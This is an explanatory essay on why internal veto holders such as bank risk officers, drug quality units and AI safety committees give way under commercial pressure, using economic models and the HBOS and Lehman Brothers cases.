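# Why Internal Veto Functions Fail Under Commercial Pressure

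## What is an internal veto, and when is it real?

An internal veto function is a person or unit inside an organisation that must approve a risky action, or whose objection should stop it. Banks have risk officers, drug factories have quality units, space agencies have engineers who must agree before a launch, and AI companies have begun to set up committees that review new models before release. These vetoes are needed when stopping is expensive, but they tend to fail in those cases.

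An internal veto holder can block colleagues' actions before they happen, and is on the same payroll as those colleagues. Three similar roles are easy to confuse with this one. An adviser may say no, but the people who wanted the action can go ahead without breaking any rule. An auditor examines what the firm has already done. A regulator can forbid an action, but works outside the company, which has no say over the regulator's pay or career.

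### The forms it takes

In a bank, the internal veto usually belongs to the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive responsible for measuring and limiting the firm's risks. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidance from the body that sets international banking standards, gives the CRO's department the job of influencing decisions that create material risk and challenging them where necessary. The department may sometimes order a business unit to reduce or hedge a position, but the guidance does not describe a general right to block a deal.

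A bank's compliance unit checks that the bank obeys laws and codes of conduct. The Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026) describes a unit that mainly advises, tests and reports. The unit can investigate breaches, and its staff should sit on the bank's committee for new products if there is one.

A drug factory's quality unit has far more power on paper. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives it authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs. Drug trials often have a monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results as they accumulate, while the company's staff stay blind to them. The committee tells the company whether to continue the trial, though formally this is usually a recommendation.

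In aerospace, the engineering authority is a group of engineers separate from the manager responsible for schedule and budget. They must agree before a vehicle that departs from its technical requirements can fly. The AI safety committee is the newest and least settled form of internal veto. It reviews a new model's test results under the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on how to test its strongest models and what safeguards they need. Some of these committees advise the chief executive, while others are part of the board.

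### The three lines model

Large firms often organize such functions under the three lines model. Business units own the risks they take, risk and compliance staff check them, and internal audit checks both for the board. Regulators have written this model into their expectations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes US guidelines under which a covered bank should have a formal written framework governing all three lines. The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which issued them, has proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which only the very largest banks exceed (OCC, 2025).

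The map also shows why a veto is hard to fit into a company. In the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the auditors' professional body (IIA 2020), risk and compliance staff provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, but they are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit stays independent by keeping out of management's decisions altogether, so it cannot block them. Any veto would have to belong to people who are part of management.

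The European Banking Authority (EBA) treats a veto for the risk officer as optional. Its *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) says the head of risk should be able to challenge management and record the grounds for an objection. Under the draft, a bank that adds a veto should specify its scope, the appeal procedure and the management body's role. The veto covers only decisions made below the management body, so it excludes the largest risk decisions, which that body makes itself.

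### Formal and real authority

The rights described so far exist on paper, and holding them does not guarantee control. The standard account of this gap is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In it, Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*, and they explain the separation between the two by differences in knowledge.

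Their model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate. Each spends effort to find out which of several projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she follows the subordinate's recommendation, because some projects would do her serious harm and their interests overlap at least partly. The subordinate, who has no right to decide, therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e.

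How hard each of them looks depends on what is at stake:

- The superior's effort solves (1 − αe)B = g′(E). Here B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of it she can expect when the subordinate gets his way, and g′(E) is her cost of looking slightly harder.
- The subordinate's effort solves (1 − E)b = h′(e), where b is his own benefit from getting his way and h′(e) is his cost of looking slightly harder.

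The superior investigates more when more money is at stake, and less when she trusts the subordinate. The subordinate investigates less when he expects her to know the answer already, because his findings will then change nothing.

Some invented numbers show how steep the effect can be. Suppose that the burden of effort rises with its square, that α is one half, and that the two conditions are E = 0.2(1 − 0.5e) and e = 0.9(1 − E). The subordinate then decides in about 70% of cases. If the superior's stake quadruples, so that 0.2 becomes 0.8, the subordinate decides in only about 9%. This happens partly because the superior looks harder and partly because the subordinate tries less, which lowers his own chance of learning the facts from 79% to 28%.

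In the paper, the subordinate proposes projects, whereas a safety officer mostly opposes them, but the same logic applies. If a chief executive decides and a risk officer advises, an uninformed chief executive follows the risk officer's advice. But if the risk officer has the right to decide and the business unit has the data, the risk officer is the uninformed superior and approves whatever the unit proposes.

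An invented example shows how the power to stop a product launch can differ from the formal right to stop it. Two companies each want to sell a new electric heater before winter. At the first, no product can ship without the signature of the head of safety. She receives the file on Friday afternoon for a Monday launch. The shops already have the stock, the engineers who designed the heater also ran the tests, and her predecessor lost the job after refusing to sign, so she signs. At the second company, the safety engineer has no vote and can only write to the chief executive. But he ran the only fire tests, the chief executive knows nothing about heat, and a house fire would ruin them both. When he writes that the heater isn't ready, the chief executive delays the launch.

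The engineer's power is fragile, though. If one retailer places an order worth a third of the year's revenue, the chief executive will start to read the test reports, ask for a second opinion and form a view. That need not be bad for safety, because a chief executive who learns the facts and wants what the engineer wants will reach the same answer. It becomes dangerous when their interests differ, which an order of that size can cause.

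The Friday file also fits the theory. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. They also show that the more urgent a decision is, the less thoroughly the superior investigates. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not check at all. An overloaded superior loses control in the same way. They suggest, without working it out formally, that someone with a project the superior would dislike might want to submit it late, and that an alert superior should treat lateness as a warning.

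### Five ways to fail

A veto works only if its holder learns of the action in time, judges it, and objects. The objection must then be binding, and the holder must keep the job afterwards. A veto can fail at any of these points, and five failures recur.

| Failure | What happens | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | The action goes ahead and nobody asks or tells the veto holder | Learning of it in time |
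| Defunded | The veto holder lacks the staff, budget, data or time to form an objection | Judging it |
| Captured | The veto holder comes to share, or depend on, the interests of those it checks | Objecting |
| Overruled | The veto holder objects and a superior proceeds anyway | Making the objection bind |
| Rule rewritten | The firm changes the limit or policy so that the action no longer breaches it | Making the objection bind |

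"In time" means before the money is spent. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can step in only after a project has started, when reversing it has a cost. She reverses it only if the loss from letting it run exceeds that cost. A veto holder who first hears of a product after its launch faces the same higher threshold.

Rewriting the rule is the hardest of the five to notice, because everyone then complies with the new rule. US drug regulations partly prevent this. The quality unit must approve the factory's procedures and specifications as well as its products, so a manager who wants a looser specification needs the unit's approval. Banks have more freedom, because the Basel Committee guidelines let them temporarily exceed their own risk limits, provided that the risk department reports the exemption to the board and monitors the position.

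Dismissal has no row of its own because it usually comes too late to affect the decision in dispute. It affects the successor, who has seen what happened to someone who objected and may prefer not to form a view. Bank standards include safeguards against this. The Basel Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve any dismissal of the CRO, and the bank to disclose it publicly and explain the reasons to its supervisor. The EBA draft would forbid a bank to remove the head of risk, compliance or internal audit without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role.

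The five failures leave very different traces, which makes it hard to tell from the record whether a veto is real. An overruled objection often survives in a memo or in minutes, but a bypassed officer has nothing to write down, and a captured one signs the approval. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that people who expect to lose do not ask. A count of zero can therefore mean that superiors always defer to the veto holder or that the veto holder has stopped objecting. Winning on minor matters also proves little, because a superior may build a reputation for staying out of them and still step in on important ones. They also suggest looking at whom others try to win over. If product managers try to win over the safety officer months before a launch, the officer probably has some power.

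### Who has to prove what

In many disputes about risk, the evidence is thin, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof, meaning whether the business must show that an action is safe or the objector must show that it is dangerous. A reviewer who is unsure or says nothing therefore stops a launch that needs approval, but not one that goes ahead unless someone objects.

If one heater in 200 has a fault that starts fires and the company tests ten, the chance that all ten pass is 0.995 to the tenth power, or about 95%. An officer who must demonstrate danger will therefore almost always have no failure to point to, and the product will be cleared. If the business must instead show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one heater in 200 has the fault, it needs about 600 tests in a row without a failure, so the same ten results fall far short. This stricter rule requires testing 590 more heaters,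 and the company might miss the winter. Even then, somebody has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards.

The default also determines who has to provide evidence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives him power. A footnote changes the model so that one of the plausible projects would lose her money. An uninformed superior then withholds consent until the subordinate gives her information that rules that project out.

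The Basel Committee's guidance sets a default of this kind for banks, saying that a bank should delay a new product until it has adequate processes for managing the risks. But the Committee notes in the same document that a chief risk officer (CRO) who sits on the committee that approves loans may later have to criticise a loan he or she approved. Some banks have therefore found it better to give the CRO only a veto. This protects the CRO's independence but gives up the favourable default, since a loan can go through if the CRO says nothing.

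### Why a firm would create one

US law requires drug makers to have a quality unit. Where the law doesn't require an internal veto, the most obvious reason to have one is that a firm's interests differ from those of the people inside it. A salesperson can collect a bonus this year for a product that may bring the firm a fine in three years. The Basel Committee defines compliance risk as the risk of legal sanctions, financial loss and reputational harm that a bank may suffer by breaking the rules. The bank bears much more of that harm than the person who made the sale, so shareholders have good reason to pay someone to block such sales.

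A veto can also improve the information behind a decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose decision nobody can overrule works harder to learn the facts, because the findings will affect what is decided. An adviser who expects to be overruled has little reason to run an extra test. But the result depends on the superior being unable to take back the right to decide, and a board that creates a safety post can usually abolish it.

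The remaining motive is to gain outsiders' trust. The Basel Committee says sound governance may let a supervisor rely more on a bank's internal processes, and customers and lenders may reason the same way. A firm with this motive benefits from a visible veto, and whether the veto works matters less, at least until something goes wrong.

None of these motives is strongest where a safety veto matters most. Aghion and Tirole predict that superiors will give away the decisions that matter relatively little to them, or on which they trust the subordinate, and keep the rest. Later researchers, including Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) in *Financial Risk Management*, studied when the independence of risk managers fails. Aghion and Tirole's model already implies that a self-interested firm will readily grant a real veto over small matters but try to keep the final say over a launch that could make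 its year a success.

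## Why do veto holders give way when money is at stake?

The cost of a delay is easier to see than the benefit. When a safety officer holds back a product for a month, the sales team can count the lost orders, and everybody knows who made the decision. If the delay prevents a fire, nobody can identify the house that would have burned down, so the benefit doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) gave two reasons why managers tend to favour production when it conflicts with safety. First, spending on production has fairly predictable results, while spending on safety does not, because accidents depend so much on chance. Second, production generates quick and clear feedback, while feedback about safety is rare, mostly bad and often misleading, and may become compelling only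 after a major accident. Reason thought the two goals were compatible in the long run, so they conflict mainly over staff and money in the short term. He based this on investigations of disasters and didn't measure how often managers favour production.

Researchers have measured a similar pattern in elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage.

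Newer research qualifies this. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters want from how they voted, without asking them. When a 2023 survey asked people to divide $100 million between the two purposes, the median answer gave 48% to preparedness, far more than the share the country actually spends on it. Both findings can be true, because people may value prevention when asked to choose, yet fail to reward it when the only sign of success is a disaster that didn't happen. Veto holders are usually in the second situation.

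### How objections lose their force

A veto holder has to make hard decisions like this one repeatedly. Suppose a safety officer reviews one launch a quarter. Each launch, as proposed, has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a delay costing $1 million would remove the danger. The expected harm is $2 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so she is right to object every time.

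If a veto holder rightly objects to ten launches, each with a 2% chance of disaster, and her superiors overrule her every time, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. She will most likely look wrong all ten times. She would have to be overruled about 35 times, over almost nine years, to have an even chance of seeing at least one disaster. If her superiors accept all ten objections instead, the firm spends $10 million with no visible benefit, and all ten launches would most likely have gone well anyway.

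A careful superior would learn little from such a record. Suppose he starts out thinking that her estimate of 2% and a lower estimate of 0.2% are equally likely to be right. After ten launches without an accident, he should give the lower estimate a probability of about 55%. But people tend to judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to volunteers, along with the results. The volunteers knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good.

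Close calls can make a veto even harder to defend. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near-miss, in which only luck had prevented failure. Participants rated the manager with the near-miss about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So after a near-miss, an officer might convince her superiors that the risk of failure is 2% and still be overruled, because that risk now worries them less.

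A near-miss's effect on risk-taking depends on how people interpret it. Bruce Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people took more risk when they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur. False alarms don't always destroy trust. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina, and the researchers found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect among residents when the second approached. But those residents were deciding about their own safety, whereas an executive who overrules a safety officer often puts other people at risk.

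Firms can also come to favour the people who push ahead. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied more than a dozen attempts to improve factories and product development. They describe how a team that skips maintenance or training raises its output at once, while its ability to do the work declines only later. In their example, a manager demands six more hours of productive work per person each week. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by neglecting training and improvement. The manager sees only the extra output, concludes that pressure works, and applies more of it next time. An executive who overrules a safety officer and ships on time can wrongly draw the same conclusion.

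Repenning and Sterman also found that firms promote people who rescue late projects, and that these people then tend to favour others like themselves. In the companies they studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems for fear of punishment, and at one firm they called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". A veto holder in such a firm will report to people who rose by delivering under pressure, and will hear bad news late. These case studies are about quality programmes, so they are weak evidence of how often vetoes fail, but they do show how a firm can weaken its veto holder without anyone deciding to.

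The officer will probably adapt, perhaps by saving her objections for the worst launches or asking for a warning label where she once asked for a delay. Each compromise can be sensible, but together they lead her colleagues to believe that most launches need no objection, so her next objection will seem out of character.

### A veto that nobody can overrule

A veto can fail even if no superior ever overrules it. Landier and colleagues model a risk manager whose refusal is final, and ask when this power leads a trader to propose the right investment. The model has four steps:

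1. A public signal indicates which of two assets is more likely to make money. The signal is right with probability μ, which is more than one half.
2. The trader proposes asset 1 or asset 2.
3. The risk manager learns how much it will cost to commit capital to that asset, and approves or refuses.
4. If he approved, the asset makes a gain or a loss.

Asset 1 is riskier because it gains more when it succeeds and loses more when it fails, but the two assets are worth the same on average before the signal arrives. Suppose asset 1 gains $10 million or loses $8 million, and asset 2 gains $6 million or loses $4 million. If the signal points to asset 2 and is right 70% of the time, the bank wants asset 2, because it earns $3 million on average while asset 1 loses $2.6 million.

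The trader receives g1 if asset 1 succeeds, a smaller reward g2 if asset 2 succeeds, and nothing if her asset loses money. Because she doesn't share the losses, the larger reward may draw her to asset 1. The risk manager receives h1 or h2, depending on which asset succeeds, but he bears the cost of the capital whatever happens. That cost represents the other investments he can no longer approve. He approves the trader's investment when his expected reward is larger than the cost.

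Suppose again that the signal points to asset 2. If the trader proposes it, the asset will succeed with probability μ, so the risk manager approves when the cost is below μh2. Let F(x) be the probability that the cost is below x. The trader then prefers asset 2 if

μ × F(μh2) × g2 > (1 − μ) × F((1 − μ)h1) × g1.

Each side multiplies the chance that the asset succeeds, the chance that the risk manager approves it, and the trader's reward. If every cost in a range is equally likely, the condition becomes

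g1/g2 < (μ/(1 − μ))² × h2/h1.

The square appears because the wrong asset is less likely to succeed and, for that reason, less likely to win approval. With no risk manager, the trader would weigh only the chances of success, and the limit would be μ/(1 − μ). For a signal that is right 70% of the time, that limit is 2.3. A risk manager who earns the same from either asset raises it to 5.4, which makes the trader behave well in all the cases between those two numbers.

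This veto works mainly by deterrence. Suppose that the risk manager receives $100,000 if either asset succeeds, and that the cost of capital is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. He then approves asset 2 in 70% of cases and asset 1 in only 30%, so the trader usually does better to propose asset 2. Once the temptation passes the limit, she proposes asset 1 every time, and the risk manager refuses 70% of her proposals instead of 30%. Although he seems much stricter, the bank is worse off because he never sees the good asset and still approves the bad one 30% of the time. Frequent refusals may therefore mean that the veto no longer deters bad proposals.

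### Pay, weak signals and job offers

Traders' pay can make the veto fail even if the risk manager's powers stay the same. The table applies the model to three invented bonus schemes, assuming the trader cares only about her expected bonus and the signal is right 70% of the time.

| Trader's bonus | If asset 1 succeeds | If asset 2 succeeds | Ratio g1/g2 | Which asset she proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
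| 10% of all gains | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 | Asset 2, even with no risk manager |
| 10% of gains above $5 million | $500,000 | $100,000 | 5.0 | Asset 2, but only because of the risk manager |
| 10% of gains above $5.2 million | $480,000 | $80,000 | 6.0 | Asset 1, despite the risk manager |

The third scheme pays the trader less than the second whichever asset succeeds, but the veto still fails under it. In the model, whether the veto holds depends on how steeply her pay rises with the gain.

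Landier and colleagues take that steepness as given. Bijlsma, Boone and Zwart (2018) offer one explanation in *Competition for traders and risk*. In their model, banks that compete harder for talented traders induce the best of them to take more risk, even when the banks bear the losses. A risk manager has no control over that labour market.

The risk manager's own pay matters as well. If he receives $200,000 instead of $100,000 when asset 1 succeeds, he approves it in 60% of cases, and the limit halves from 5.4 to 2.7. At about $233,000 he approves both assets equally often and adds nothing, although he keeps his formal authority. Landier and colleagues conclude that a risk manager can act as a counterweight only if he gains little when the investments he checks succeed.

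Weak information undermines the veto in a similar way. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, the limit is 2.25 even when the risk manager earns the same from both assets, and the second bonus scheme fails too. A risk manager is therefore weakest where evidence is thin, as it often is for a new product. Riskier assets are also harder to control. If asset 1 can gain $12 million or lose $10 million, its average value is unchanged, but the second scheme now pays seven times as much for it as for asset 2, so the veto fails even though no contract or rule has changed.

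In the model, a bank can also remedy this by charging more for capital when the signal is against an asset, which gives the risk manager a stronger reason to refuse it. In the third bonus scheme, a surcharge of $3,000 would be enough to make the trader propose asset 2 again. Landier and colleagues prove that some surcharge always works, but note that banks have had trouble applying one. The Swiss bank UBS reported after its losses in the 2008 crisis that it had passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting the price for what they did. A surcharge also works less well when the information is poor, or when the bank bases it on market prices that understate the danger, as they are most likely to do in a boom.

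So far the trader can influence the risk manager only through her choice of asset. Landier and colleagues then let her offer him something in return for approval, such as a lucrative job on the trading side. Under the second bonus scheme, her best offer is worth $60,000 to him and raises the chance that he approves asset 1 from 30% to 90%. After paying for the favour, she can expect $81,000, compared with $49,000 from proposing asset 2 honestly. When the risk manager's reward equals the trader's bonus for asset 2, as it does here, such offers lower the limit from 5.4 to about 3.7.

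The danger grows with the gap between what the trader and the risk manager gain from the risky asset, because the trader can then afford to share more. Flat pay keeps the risk manager independent, but if that pay is low, a job offer from the trading floor becomes more tempting. Even without an explicit offer, a risk manager who hopes to move there one day has a reason to be agreeable.

Landier and colleagues give the example of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader whose unauthorised bets cost the French bank Société Générale about €5 billion. Kerviel had earlier worked in the bank's back office, and the bank mentioned collusion by a middle-office employee in its inquiry. The case shows that people do move from support jobs to trading and that staff outside the trading desk may collude with a trader, but not that anyone gave approval in return for career advancement.

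The model leaves out much of what makes a real veto hard to use. The risk manager's reward is zero whether the loss is small or ruinous, so he refuses assets because capital is scarce, not because he fears a disaster. Nobody can dismiss him, hurry him or hide the signal from him. He and the trader meet once, so he cannot lose credibility over a series of objections. The limits of 5.4 and 3.7 depend on assuming that all capital costs in the range are equally likely. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size, and only data on real banks can show whether independent risk managers reduce risk.

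### When rivals may act first

In that model the trader's interests differ from the bank's. A firm can also drop its checks when everyone inside it wants the same thing. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) assumes that each firm maximises its own value, that checking takes time, and that rivals may take the opportunity first.

In the model, many firms search for the same mispriced asset. A trade's value to a firm depends on the mispricing, which is the same for every firm, and on the trade's fit with the risks the firm already carries, which may be good or bad. Each firm must decide in advance whether to run a system that checks the fit. The system blocks every bad trade but delays the good ones, and the opportunity disappears once enough firms have traded.

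Suppose the mispricing is worth 1, and the fit adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. A trade without a check is worth 1 on average. With a check, the firm makes only the good trades, which are worth 4 and occur half the time, so an opportunity it reaches in time is worth 2 on average. Checking is more profitable if the delay leaves the firm with more than half its original chance of trading.

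In a boom, the mispricing rises to 2. An unchecked trade is now worth 2 and a checked one 2.5, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the opportunity remains after the delay. Bad trades still lose money, but delay now costs the firm more.

How long the opportunity lasts depends on whether the other firms check their trades. Suppose the search takes ten days on average, a check takes five days, and the opportunity is gone once a quarter of the firms have traded. If all firms check, the opportunity lasts about 12 days. If none do, it lasts about three, because firms trade sooner and also make the bad trades that a check would have stopped. The table shows what one firm can expect to earn under the model's equations.

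| What the rivals do | Normal market, firm checks | Normal market, firm skips the check | Boom, firm checks | Boom, firm skips the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All check | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| None check | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the normal market, a firm should check if it expects its rivals to check and skip the check if it expects them to skip it, so either pattern can persist. In the boom, a firm earns more by skipping the check, whatever its rivals do. Every firm then earns 0.50, though all could have earned 1.25 by checking. Even in the normal market, careful firms earn 1.00. Bouvard and Lee call this a race to the bottom and show that better market conditions can leave all the competitors worse off.

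More competitors make the race more likely, and so does faster trading if the checks don't speed up equally. Better technology therefore may not help, because it can shorten the search as well as the check. Time pressure also makes firms less responsive to danger. The decision to check depends on how much harm the check could prevent when there is plenty of time, but only on whether the trade looks profitable on average when there is almost none, however bad the worst case is.

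Such a firm can weaken a risk officer's veto without overruling him. Bouvard and Lee suggest reading the model in terms of limits on the size of a trader's position, above which the trader needs approval. A firm that wants to move faster rewrites the rule by raising the limit, so more trades go ahead without approval even if the risk officer keeps his title and his right to refuse.

Pressures within and between firms can also add up. *Risk Management Failures* (2014), a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract, describes an early version of this model in which firms must pay traders both to search for opportunities and to comply with checks. Competition then makes compliance more expensive, which worsens the race between firms.

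Bouvard and Lee say the years before the 2008 crisis fit their theory. The 15 largest US underwriters of mortgage securities doubled their output between 2004 and 2006, and two of the most aggressive, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, later failed. Checking risks was also slow; large US banks surveyed in 2013 took several months to complete comprehensive stress tests. But steep bonuses, heavy borrowing and optimism could explain the same failures. In another version of the paper, *Competition Theory of Risk Management Failures* (2019), Bouvard and Lee write that they know of no rigorous evidence bearing directly on the theory.

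### Why one careful firm is not enough

If veto holders give way because firms are racing each other, giving one firm's risk officer more power will not solve the problem. In the boom described above, a firm that insists on checking while its rivals rush earns nothing, because its check takes five days and the opportunity lasts three, so its owners would have good reason to take that power back.

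Bouvard and Lee compare several things a regulator could do. Capital requirements, which make a bank fund itself with more of its owners' money, may change how much the bank fears a bad trade, but a slow bank would still lose to a fast one. A tax on each trade lowers the reward for being first. In the example, a tax of 1 would turn the boom back into the normal market, where careful firms can survive, though a rush could still persist. But the tax would also stop some trades worth making. Slowing the whole market down could also hurt people who need to buy or sell quickly.

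They therefore favour mandatory standards for the quality of risk management. A firm has much less to fear from the delay if it knows its rivals must also check. As a precedent, they cite the US Federal Reserve, which in 2014 rejected the capital plans of Citibank, HSBC, RBS Citizens and Santander because of weaknesses in how those banks assessed risk. The *Competition Theory* version adds that regulators should hold firms liable for violations and subsidise better risk information systems. Faster checks prevent bad trades with less delay.

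The example also suggests that a voluntary agreement could work in the normal market. A firm that trusts its rivals to check will want to check too, so a credible promise may be enough. In the boom, each firm gets 1.39 by breaking the promise and 1.25 by keeping it, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. An agreement that firms reach in calm times may therefore collapse when the opportunities become most valuable.

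The strength of the case for standards depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, each firm bears the cost of its own bad trades, and the check never makes a mistake. If customers or the public bore part of the harm, the case would be stronger, because firms would value checking less and abandon it sooner. If the checks were slow and caught little, forcing every firm to perform them could do more harm than good.

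Caution can also be more profitable than the basic model allows. In one extension, a reckless firm may go bankrupt and leave its future business to the survivors. A careful firm with many reckless rivals can therefore expect less competition later, and under some conditions careful and reckless firms coexist. Bouvard and Lee still expect a race when bankruptcies destroy value rather than just shift business to other firms.

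The model does not include a risk officer who can object and be overruled, or who has a career to protect, because the firm chooses its system before any particular trade appears. The theory also requires an opportunity that rivals can take. If a company is the only supplier of a product and its customers will wait, competition to act first cannot explain why it skips a check. The more likely explanation is how it pays and promotes its own people.

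## What happened when bank risk and compliance officers objected?

Pay and promotion explain much of what happened at HBOS, the British bank formed when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001. HBOS is one of five banks where official or commissioned investigators later reconstructed who had objected, or should have, and what the bank did. Investigators study banks where something went wrong, so these cases can show how objections fail but not how often they fail.

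### HBOS replaces its head of regulatory risk

HBOS appraised its executives against a list of qualities that included courage, pace and "heroic optimism". The list did not include risk, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the inquiry by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA. In January 2004 their predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), told the bank that its controls were inadequate and raised its capital requirement from 9.0% to 9.5%.

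Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk the same month. He reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis, and his job was to oversee and challenge how executives complied with FSA rules, but its limits were vague. Risk staff inside each division reported to that division's head. The accountants KPMG later found that nobody had cleared up the confusion over what Moore's unit was supposed to do.

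In November 2004 HBOS told Moore he was redundant. He complained to the FSA that the bank had dismissed him for doing his job well and for blowing the whistle. According to the BBC, the bank said that Moore lost his post in a restructuring and that a banker with 20 years' experience replaced him, reporting directly to the chief executive. In The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back Crosby claims*, Moore answers that the regulator required his role, so the bank could not have made it redundant.

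HBOS's audit committee asked KPMG to investigate. KPMG interviewed 28 people for about 80 hours and found no evidence that Moore had lost his job because he did it too well. It blamed his poor relations with senior colleagues, and gave weight to strong criticism from the non-executive directors. The FCA and PRA consider the review thorough but think KPMG was the wrong choice, because it was HBOS's auditor and Moore was a former KPMG partner. Under current standards, a bank's board should approve the dismissal of a risk chief, but that might not have saved Moore's job, since some of his critics were on the board.

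Listening to Moore might not have saved HBOS. He told the FSA that he had met resistance in the retail division and that his relations with the other divisions were good. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimates that the corporate, international and treasury divisions lost enough to make the bank insolvent (*Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, 2013). In his evidence to Parliament in 2009, Moore went further than his original complaint, saying he had warned that the bank was "going too fast" and endangered financial stability. James Crosby, the chief executive who had removed him, resigned from the FSA, where he was by then deputy chairman (*FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*).

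The choice of successor is easier to judge. Jo Dawson, the first group risk director, had no experience in risk, and her new job included overseeing a sales business she had been responsible for. HBOS had hired a headhunter to look at outside candidates but preferred an internal one because it would cost less. Crosby assured the FSA that Dawson had to succeed in the post to use it as a "launch pad for a more senior role". Three people held the post between 2005 and 2008, none for more than 18 months. In Landier and colleagues' model, a trader tempts the risk manager with a better job. At HBOS, the post itself created that temptation, because a director who expects to join a business division soon has good reason not to make enemies there.

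The FSA approved Dawson after KPMG raised no objection, and the FCA and PRA think this was defensible at the time because she had specialists to support her. One of them soon left. Angela Smith, who ran financial and operational risk, told supervisors in March 2005 that the board had deliberately kept risk management short of resources. The supervisors briefed colleagues about this but made no significant investigation. They also noted that Smith had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which might explain why she "came across so negatively". A bank can unintentionally discredit its objectors by passing them over.

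Andy Hornby, who succeeded Crosby, said that the risk director had one of the largest roles in coordinating the bank's yearly process for setting its risk appetite. Dawson replied that the risk team had little involvement, and that nobody invited it to the meetings where the chief executive and finance director challenged each division's plans.

In September 2005 the FSA told Dawson that a key test of her department was whether it could get the divisions to stop doing things. Opinions of the department improved under her successor, Dan Watkins, whom the audit committee's chairman called the best head of risk he had seen at HBOS. But the bank regularly raised limits it was about to breach. Its corporate division also agreed loans that failed the bank's own tests, hoping to sell them on, but often could not. By mid-2007 internal audit had lowered its rating of the bank's controls from satisfactory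 to "adequate with reservations".

HBOS failed in October 2008 and Lloyds took it over. The government invested £20.5 billion of public money in the combined group. Bright Law's *Case study* quotes the parliamentary commission, which concluded that the weakness of the group risk function was "a matter of design, not accident".

The outside checks failed too. The FSA removed the extra capital requirement in December 2004, citing its confidence in the expertise of the group's risk and audit staff, although it already knew that Moore was leaving. It had relied on a review by the accountants PwC, who had found the risk framework broadly sound but thought it too early to judge the part Moore had just taken over.

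### Lehman Brothers raises the limit

At Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, the risk chief lost her argument before most of the dangerous deals came up. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) gives the findings of the lawyer the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate. In 2006 Lehman began keeping more of the risky assets, such as commercial property and loans for company buyouts, that it had previously bought to sell on. Its main control was a "risk appetite" limit, based on how much it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit.

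On paper, Lehman's risk limit was a strong rule. Valukas told Congress that Lehman had described the limit to its regulator in writing as a "binding constraint" it could not exceed under any circumstances. If the firm did exceed it, a committee had to decide what to do. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, sat on that committee with the top executives and the finance chief, but Valukas also testified that the risk function reported to the head of a business line.

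For 2007, Antoncic wanted to raise the limit from $2.3 billion to $2.6 or $2.7 billion, but other senior managers wanted more. They settled on $3.3 billion and justified it partly by changing how Lehman calculated the figure. After two more increases, the limit reached $4.0 billion by December 2007, 74% above its level a year earlier.

Lehman broke even the higher limits. Between May and August 2007, it left a $2.3 billion stake in Archstone, a property company, out of its calculation. Including the stake promptly would have shown that the firm was over the limit. After Lehman counted it, the firm stayed over the limit for several more months and then raised the limit again.

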